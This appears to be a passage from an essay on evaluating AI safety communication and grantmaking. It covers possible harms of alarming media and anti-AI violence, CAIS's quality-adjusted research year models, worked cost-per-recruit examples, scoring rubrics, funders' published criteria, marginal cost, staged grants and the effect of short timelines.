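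The best-known study of climate anxiety, by Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021), gives some idea of the possible scale. Of the 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 it surveyed in ten countries, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. We can't use these figures to estimate how many people a video about AI would distress, because the survey measured feelings at one time and did not test whether any message caused them. Many of the respondents had also experienced floods or heatwaves themselves. The survey does suggest that worry about a global threat can interfere with ordinary life, and that interference is a better definition of harm than worry alone.

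A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 study objected to measuring success by how many people have "a new nightmare to stress them out". A member of the Observatory replied that people have a right to know, and that learning about the risk had caused him stress but also led him to meaningful work. The right to know is a good reason to publish an accurate explanation, but not to make it more frightening than it needs to be. His experience may also be unusual, since most viewers will not find a career in the subject.

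Several people have suggested giving viewers practical steps to relieve their dread. This is plausible, but it could increase the dread if the steps seem trivial compared with the danger. A team could test it by showing one group an ending with the steps and another group an ending without them, then asking both groups a week later about sleep, concentration and hopelessness.

### Encouragement of violence

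In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says nobody knows where he is.

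In a statement quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI said that Kirchner had "betrayed our core values" and that the group was deeply committed to nonviolence. Transformer reports that PauseAI also condemned violence. Kirchner had once been involved in PauseAI, but Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience.

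People disagree about whether warnings of extinction are partly to blame for such incidents. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups critically, told Goldman that apocalyptic claims can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of peaceful campaign groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. One of Stop AI's leaders added that peaceful organising gives people an alternative to violence.

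They were speaking after an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. A 20-year-old man charged over the attack has pleaded not guilty. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, sees a potential for terrorism motivated by opposition to AI but found no coordinated campaign. There have been too few incidents to estimate how much any video or book changes the risk.

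Monitoring a project's own forum may not reveal much either. The suspect in the April attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server, and PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after a firm "yes". Counting explicit calls for violence would have found none in either place, so moderators also need to record and follow up on worrying questions and sudden departures.

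### Putting harm into the evaluation

A team should list possible harms before release, while it can still change the material. The table gives an indicator for each harm discussed above. The thresholds are illustrative, and every indicator except the second and last requires a control group.

| Harm | Indicator | Reading that requires a change |
|---|---|---|
| People believe only that AI is powerful | Share who think it powerful but easy to make safe | Up by 3 points or more |
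| People speed up AI development | First jobs of people who used the project's career links | More than a quarter in capabilities work |
| The material misleads | Questions about the main caveats and expert opinion | Viewers score lower than the control group |
| A forecast fails | Trust in the project after hearing that its date has slipped | Down by 10 points or more |
| Politics polarises | Support for safety rules, by party | Down among supporters of either party |
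| Viewers suffer distress | Trouble sleeping or working a week later | Up by 2 points or more |
| Someone turns to violence | Moderators' records and members' reports | Any credible threat, which goes to the police at once |

The questions must be able to detect people getting worse as well as better. A survey with answers as lopsided as those in Wilson's pilot could easily miss harm. The final score must also be able to fall below zero. Suppose the animation corrects one false belief for 10,000 of its 100,000 viewers but gives 2% of all viewers a new false belief, which the team considers three times as bad. The score is 10,000 − 3 × 2,000 = 4,000. If 4% acquire the new belief, the score is −2,000, and a larger audience at the same rates would lower it further.

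Some weights will be guesses, and a team that likes its own video will tend to guess low. The team should therefore commit to its weights before the trial and ask a critic to propose alternatives.

Critics should also see the script before filming, when changes are easier to make. Friendly reviewers may not notice a missing caveat because they already know it. Paying two informed sceptics $1,000 each would have added just over 1% to the AI 2027 video's $160,000 cost. The team can reject objections, but it should write down why, and it can publish those reasons beside the video.

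Finally, the team needs a condition for stopping, and someone who didn't make the video should decide whether the results meet it. For example, the team could agree not to release the animation if viewers do worse than the control group on the question about expert opinion. Harms that appear later are harder to handle, because deleting a video doesn't change what people have learned from it. The team can limit the damage by first showing the video to a few thousand people and paying for promotion only after checking the indicators. If a central claim later proves false, the team should stop the promotion that day, correct the video or take it down, and tell subscribers what was wrong.

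## Comparing projects and deciding what to fund

A funder with $100,000 may have to choose between a website, a research workshop and a group that briefs politicians. These projects report their results in different units, such as readers, papers and meetings. The funder needs either a common unit or a sensible way to choose without one.

### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and field-building, tried to create such a unit in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes models that estimate a programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The definition assumes that the scientist works now, is at peak productivity, stays in the profession,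 and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

Other kinds of research time count for more or less than this:

*QARYs per participant = job weight × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)*

A programme's benefit is the total QARYs with the programme minus the total without it. In CAIS's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists and gives each a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Without discounts, each scientist adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

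CAIS applied the model to three events at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference: an evening social, a workshop with prizes for papers, and a competition to detect trojans (hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave). The table shows how each estimate changed as the model became more detailed.

| QARYs after each step | Social | Workshop | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants, at 0.6 each | 180 | 340 | 120 |
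| Adding job weights | 400 | 710 | 45 |
| Adding the relevance of their research | 2,100 | 5,200 | 360 |
| Adding productivity, departures and time discounts | 150 | 360 | 26 |
| Cost | $5,200 | $110,000 | $65,000 |
| QARYs per million dollars | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

The job weights were 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. These weights raised the scores of the social and the workshop, which attracted more professors, and lowered the competition's score. The last adjustments divided all three estimates by about 14, mainly because CAIS valued research a year from now 20% less than research today.

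### Why people questioned the figures

On these estimates, a social that cost a few thousand dollars achieved more than five times as much as a $65,000 competition. One reader examined the code and found that the estimate for the social worked out to about half a QARY per attendee. CAIS had counted roughly 300 attendees, including anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. In the model, the event made attendees' later research about 25% more relevant on average, an effect the reader found surprisingly large. The reader also noticed that one calculation divided by 400 attendees, although the model's average was about 312, and suspected that one of the numbers was wrong.

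In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, CAIS warned that most of its inputs were "first-pass guesses", which people supplied after brief thought and CAIS then adjusted for consistency. To estimate relevance, CAIS asked practitioners what they thought participants worked on and how the event had changed this. It conceded that this method was not robust, and recommended comparing participants' research records before and after an event with those of similar people who did not take part.

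CAIS's guess about relevance was especially important. It also modelled an imaginary competition on making AI systems averse to seeking power, a topic it considered ten times as relevant as trojans. The imaginary competition scored 490 QARYs for $50,000, while the real one, on trojans, scored 26 for $65,000. CAIS acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could change the results by a factor of more than 1,000.

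The unit can also be confusing. Paying one talented scientist to study trojans for a year scored 84 QARYs, and several readers asked how one person could do 84 years of research in a year. The score is high because CAIS rated the scientist at ten times the average ability and trojans at ten times the relevance of adversarial robustness, which makes 100 before discounts reduce it to 84.

The models still had some value because CAIS published its code, which let an outsider find a possible mistake in it. If a funder had only said that the social seemed very worthwhile, nobody could have traced that claim to an assumption about 300 people's later research. The modellers did not recommend spending everything on socials, partly because a social is hard to scale up.

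### What a research-only unit leaves out

A QARY counts only research. An adviser who persuades a minister to require safety tests adds no QARYs, nor does a website that helps voters understand AI. ControlAI's briefings would score zero unless they led someone into research. The modellers recognised this limitation and suggested that a funder could set an exchange rate between QARYs and other results.

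Suppose a funder considers one QARY as valuable as 500 people who understand AI better for at least a year. A $100,000 research programme that adds 10 QARYs is worth as much as an information project that adds 5,000 such people. If the rate should have been 50 or 5,000 people per QARY, the funder might choose the wrong project even with perfect data on both, but writing the rate down at least lets a colleague disagree with it.

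A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on catastrophic risks, suggested to Jason Green-Lowe that funders compare projects in "micro-dooms". One micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so a project that lowers the chance by 0.01 percentage points counts as 100 micro-dooms. The same unit can be used for research, advocacy and public information. But using it requires estimating how much an intermediate result lowers the risk, and there are almost no data on that. The manager later told Green-Lowe that he had come to think correct estimates were very difficult, and that funders mostly have to make best-guess qualitative judgements.

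Estimating an intermediate result is more manageable, as long as the funder keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is.

### One grant from start to finish

Suppose the team behind a reference website asks for $100,000 to write and promote new articles, and expects the money to bring 180,000 visits. All figures in this example are illustrative, and for simplicity each visit is by a different person.

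| Step | Rate | Number of people | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the site | | 180,000 | $0.56 |
| Read an article properly | 20% | 36,000 | $2.78 |
| Learn something they would otherwise have missed | 5% | 1,800 | $56 |
| Retain it | 25% | 450 | $222 |
| Enter the field because of it | 1 in 500 | 0.9 | $111,000 |

The same grant therefore costs 56 cents per visit, $222 per lasting learner or about $111,000 per recruit. A funder who wants a better-informed public should use the cost per lasting learner, and one who wants more researchers should use the cost per recruit. A funder who values both results can add their values together, but shouldn't count the full $100,000 as the cost of each.

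The figure of $111,000 looks more precise than it is. Suppose each of the four rates could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some of them will probably cancel out, and the combined uncertainty is a factor of

*3^√4 = 3² = 9*

in either direction. The cost per recruit could be anywhere from about $12,000 to $1 million.

The errors may be correlated, because an optimistic team tends to overestimate every rate. If all four rates were three times too high, a recruit would cost 81 times as much as expected, or $9 million. A funder can reduce this risk by asking different people to estimate different rates without seeing the final result.

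### Which measurement to buy first

The four rates are equally uncertain, so knowing any one of them perfectly would narrow the range from a factor of 9 to about 6.7. The best measurement is therefore the one that comes closest to that reduction for the least money. The costs below assume the same pay as in the animation trial, and $50 an hour for a programmer.

| Rate to measure | Method | Cost | Cost per recruit afterwards |
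|---|---|---|---|
| Reading properly | Record how far and how long visitors read | $500 | $16,000 to $750,000 |
| Learning | Randomised trial with 1,570 people per group | $16,300 | $15,000 to $810,000 |
| Retention | Quiz the trial's participants again after a month | $5,600 more | Hardly any narrower |
| Entering the field | Follow the 450 lasting learners | Unknown, since nobody can identify them | Hardly any narrower |

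Recording how people read is the best value, since it narrows the range about 45 times as much per dollar as the trial. It takes a programmer about ten hours and covers all 180,000 visits, so the main remaining doubt is what counts as reading properly, for which the table allows a factor of 1.2.

The trial is large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect, but its margin of error is about 3.5 points, so if it measures 5 points, the true effect could easily be 2 or 8. Combining its result with the original estimate still leaves that rate uncertain by a factor of about 1.8.

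The follow-up is less able to detect the effect. If a quarter of the effect remains, the team is looking for a difference of 1.25 points, but with about 1,080 people per group returning, the margin of error would be over 4 points. The result could be consistent with readers having forgotten everything or nothing.

Funders can't learn much from the number of recruits either, because a site that performs exactly as predicted will still produce none about 41% of the time. They would have to combine data from dozens of similar grants to estimate the last rate well. They could start by asking several courses to record where their applicants first read about AI safety, which would cost little and could show that hardly anyone comes from websites.

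### When an evaluation is worth its cost

A narrower range helps a funder only if it might change a decision. Suppose the funder could instead support the mentorship programme from earlier, which adds one worker per $167,000, or 0.6 for $100,000. The website already has visitors, and the funder thinks there is a 30% chance that only 7% of them read properly, a 40% chance that 20% do, and a 30% chance that 60% do. With the other rates unchanged, the website would add 0.3, 0.9 or 2.7 recruits respectively.

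Without more information, the funder should choose the website, which adds about 1.3 recruits on average. Measuring how people read changes the decision only in the worst case, when the funder would switch to the mentorship programme and gain 0.3 workers. The measurement is therefore worth

*0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3) × $167,000 = about $15,000*

The funder should be willing to pay $500 for the measurement, but not $20,000. For a similar grant of $5,000, the same measurement would be worth only about $750, because there is less money to redirect. It could be worth more if other funders would also use the result.

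The time evaluators spend on a project can be worth more than the money spent on measuring its results. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. In a 2,000-hour year, that is $15,000 per hour. If that grantmaker spends ten hours on a $20,000 application, decisions about $150,000 of other grants may have to wait. The post is a job advertisement, so the writer has a reason to stress the shortage. But a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker has also described good proposals waiting too long, or failing, because nobody had time to assess them. In March 2026, this person estimated very roughly that 30 to 60 full-time staff were investigating AI safety grants worldwide.

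Small grants need quick decisions and light reporting. A funder can still learn from them by properly investigating a random one in ten a year later. Grantees won't know who will be checked, and the funder will get a fairer picture than it would from volunteered success stories.

### Scoring rubrics

Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy closed after several funders turned it down, thinks AI safety funders rely far too much on intuition. He used to help run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. If no number was suitable, independent judges scored the programme against detailed written criteria. Applicants knew the criteria in advance and could see everyone's scores afterwards.

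By contrast, Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe in its rejection that his group's "counterfactual impact" did not clear an "especially high bar", but did not say how high the bar was or how staff had judged the impact. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. Green-Lowe says that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected for about $2 million, he might have changed the group's plans or refused the job.

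Green-Lowe also thinks rubrics are especially important in AI safety because funders get almost no feedback from final results, and without written criteria, staff can favour familiar people and topics without noticing. He would let a funder overrule a score if it explains why. He thinks large funders can afford this work. Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and he calculated that about half a percent of that would pay for at least two full-time staff to design and explain criteria.

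One grantmaker objected that advocacy groups would pursue points instead of results, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that the rubric could also score the quality of the meetings. This would help, but the main difference between advocacy and homelessness work would remain. A shelter can be scored on the result it is trying to achieve, which is more people sleeping in decent beds. For advocacy groups, Green-Lowe suggests measures such as edits to bills and mentions in newspapers, and nobody knows how much these lower the chance of a catastrophe.

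The weights in a rubric can also decide the result. Suppose project A scores 9 out of 10 for track record and 4 for potential, while project B scores 3 and 9. If track record counts for 60%, A wins by 7.0 to 5.4. If it counts for 40%, B wins by 6.6 to 6.0. A rubric makes such choices visible, as the QARY models did, but it can't show which weights are right.

### Expert judgement and a few large successes

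The case for judgement is strongest for new projects, because a few of them may achieve most of the results. EA Funds, which runs grantmaking funds for donors in the effective altruism movement, expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. It takes applications from anyone, partly because it expects some of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to request.

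A rubric that gave many points for experience might have rejected MATS when it was starting out. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, recalls that the funder first supported what became MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when it was a side project by a few people at Stanford. The programme had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows.

But the example was chosen because it succeeded. To judge whether Coefficient Giving is good at spotting such projects, we would need to know about all the similar projects it funded in 2019 and those it turned down. The programme could also have scored points for its potential on a rubric.

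It takes a long time to tell a good early-stage fund from a bad one. Suppose each grant has a 5% chance of great success. A fund that makes 20 grants will have no great successes 36% of the time. Even with 60 grants, this happens about 5% of the time. Donors should therefore be patient, but a fund could use this argument to excuse years of poor choices.

Grantmakers can record a prediction with each grant, such as "a 5% chance of 30 or more graduates in the field within five years". A donor can later check whether the predictions were roughly right across the whole fund. Grantmakers should also write down their scores before discussing an application, so that the most senior person doesn't influence the other scores.

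A published rubric seems clearly better than intuition when a funder is choosing between ten established courses, because it can count graduates, costs and response rates in the same way for each. For a first grant to two students with an unusual idea, a short written argument and a prediction are probably more useful than a score out of 100.

### What the main funders publish

Most of the main funders give applicants some idea of what they want, but usually too little to predict a decision.

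Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance lists six considerations: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. It says staff apply these "holistically" and gives no weights. It also warns that most people who send an expression of interest will not receive feedback. Coefficient Giving closed the call in January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time looking for important gaps themselves.

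Coefficient Giving's capacity-building programme, which can fund courses, websites and videos, is still open. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* asks for projects that bring in new people, support those already in the field or improve public discussion of advanced AI. It gives many examples but no scoring system. For media projects, Coefficient Giving wants thoughtful, evidence-based discussion that covers new subjects or brings familiar ones to new audiences. Applicants could reasonably include evidence about who their audience is and what it learns, although the programme doesn't require a trial.

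At the Long-Term Future Fund, one investigator rated each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add ratings, and the fund approved applications whose average rating passed a threshold. The threshold was once between 2.0 and 2.5, and later rose to 2.9. Green-Lowe considered this scoring system a step in the right direction, but an applicant can't tell from a single number whether the problem was the budget, the idea or the team.

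That fund is now closing, having made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and will typically make grants of less than $150,000. The new fund has promised quarterly reports on its grants, with explanations of representative ones, and plans to publish the first before the end of 2026. It asks donors to judge it by these reports rather than its launch announcement.

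At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several recommenders assess applications for the same round. The fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes one track with three recommenders and a budget of $2 million to $4 million. Using several recommenders reduces the effect of one person's taste, but only if they form their own views. One recommender told Green-Lowe that they were mainly deferring to people in Washington.

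Manifund is the most open about individual decisions. It lists 331 grants by 22 named people, worth $5.1 million in total, and many include a public explanation. Joel Becker, for instance, gave $150,000 to a small research group in Sydney and said his colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. Some grantmakers also disclose that they work with the organisation they are funding. These explanations and disclosures help outsiders judge a grantmaker's reasoning, but each grantmaker uses their own standards, and some grants have no explanation.

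Applicants' abilities matter a great deal in these decisions. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a 2026 post by someone developing a course for grantmakers, includes questions about how competent applicants are and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Endorsements are useful evidence, particularly for a new project, but they favour people who already know others in the field. A funder should therefore ask applicants without such contacts for a work sample.

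### What the next dollar buys

A funder also needs to know a project's marginal cost-effectiveness, meaning how much the next dollar will achieve. This can be much lower than the project's average so far.

In CAIS's models, for example, the $110,000 workshop scored 360 QARYs, and a version with $75,000 less prize money scored 250. The first $35,000 bought 250 QARYs at $140 each, while the last $75,000 bought 110 at about $680 each. The average cost of roughly $306 per QARY doesn't reflect the cost in either part of the budget.

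Suppose the team behind the website in the worked example asks for another $100,000. They have already written their best articles and reached the easiest audience, so the second grant brings only half as many visits as the first and adds 0.45 recruits. That is $222,000 per recruit, compared with $167,000 for the mentorship programme, so the funder should give the next $100,000 to the mentorship programme unless its cost per recruit is rising too. Averaging the two website grants gives $148,000 per recruit, which makes the website look like the better choice.

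The easiest way to find out what extra money would change is to ask applicants what they would do with half the money and with twice as much. AI Safety Camp, which runs online research projects, published two budgets: one of $58,000, which would pay two organisers for four months, and one of $313,000, most of which would go to stipends for participants. A donor who knows that others will cover the first $58,000 should ask what the stipends would change, rather than judge the extra $255,000 by the camp's past results.

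Donors to a fund have the same problem, since they may learn little from its famous successes about the projects it can't yet afford. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalised versions of grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. It told donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. More funds should publish lists like this.

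### Releasing money in stages

When a funder is unsure about a project, it can pay for a small part first and decide on the rest later. Coefficient Giving typically starts with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then considers renewing the grant at a larger scale. It may add money early if the project is clearly succeeding.

Its 2026 call for people to found new organisations sets out three stages.

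| Stage | Amount | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to test the idea and build a team | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed, to launch the organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale, to expand it | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not fixed |

According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can apply for the next stage after as little as three months if the work is going well. A fixed schedule could slow down the best projects.

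The website's funder could do something similar by releasing $20,000 first. That should bring about 36,000 visits, more than enough to measure how many people read properly. If the funder is willing to pay up to $200,000 per recruit and has not changed its other estimates, the share of visitors who read properly must be at least

*20% × $111,000 ÷ $200,000 = 11%*

The funder can agree to release the other $80,000 if the share is above 11%. If the share is lower, the funder can keep the money or ask the team to improve the articles and try again.

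The condition should depend on a result that the team can observe in time and can't easily buy. The team could reach a target for visits by advertising to people who leave at once. A three-month target for recruits would be useless, since nobody would have had time to change careers.

Paying a grant in stages also has drawbacks. A good editor may refuse a job that could end after ten weeks, and the team may spend much of that time preparing its next application. EA Funds notes that people who can't get money quickly may choose a safer option, such as a PhD. Paying a $10,000 grant all at once is usually simpler. For larger grants, the funder can promise staff enough notice to find other work if the second payment isn't coming.

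### How short timelines change the choice

Short timelines favour projects that produce results soon. The 20% annual discount in the QARY models has the same effect, since it makes one year of research today worth as much as six years of research eight years from now. CAIS defended the rate mainly by arguing that early researchers can shape a young field. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful once researchers can study more advanced systems might prefer later work. If they valued each year's research 20% more than the previous year's, one year of research today would be worth only 0.23 years of research eight years from now. A funder choosing between a student group and a workshop for professionals could easily decide differently depending on which view they held.

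For example, suppose the website's recruits need three years before they can do useful research and then work for 20 years. As in the earlier example, the mentorship programme adds some new workers and helps others start six months sooner.

| Years of work for each $100,000 | If only the next three years matter | If full careers matter |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 0 | 18 |
| Mentorship programme | 2.5 | 12.7 |

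If *p* is the chance that only the next three years matter, the two projects are equally good when

*18 × (1 − p) = 2.5p + 12.7 × (1 − p)*

which gives a *p* of about 68%. A funder who thinks short timelines are less likely than that should prefer the website. But a year of safety work may be worth more if there is little time left. If it is worth three times as much, the break-even chance falls to 41%. The website's estimate is also uncertain by a factor of nine, so the gap between 18 and 12.7 is far too small to settle the choice by itself.

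The website looks better if the funder also values the 450 people who understand AI better. Those people can vote, write to a representative or give a colleague sensible advice this year, without retraining.

Short timelines also favor evaluations that give results soon. A lottery among applicants that gives its first results after 18 months takes up half of a three-year period, so the funder might be able to act on the results only once. Recording how people read is still worthwhile because it takes only a few weeks. An evaluation that started years ago is also valuable because its results are available now.

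Some people think funders should spend faster. EA Funds expects a large increase in donations from people who have made money from AI, and argues that new organisations have to exist before that money arrives. It cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give, though not all of this would go to AI safety. EA Funds is trying to raise money itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still reasonable for small first grants, since an organisation that starts now will have a record for donors to examine in two years. It is weaker for a large grant to an untested project, because the same money could pay for several smaller attempts.
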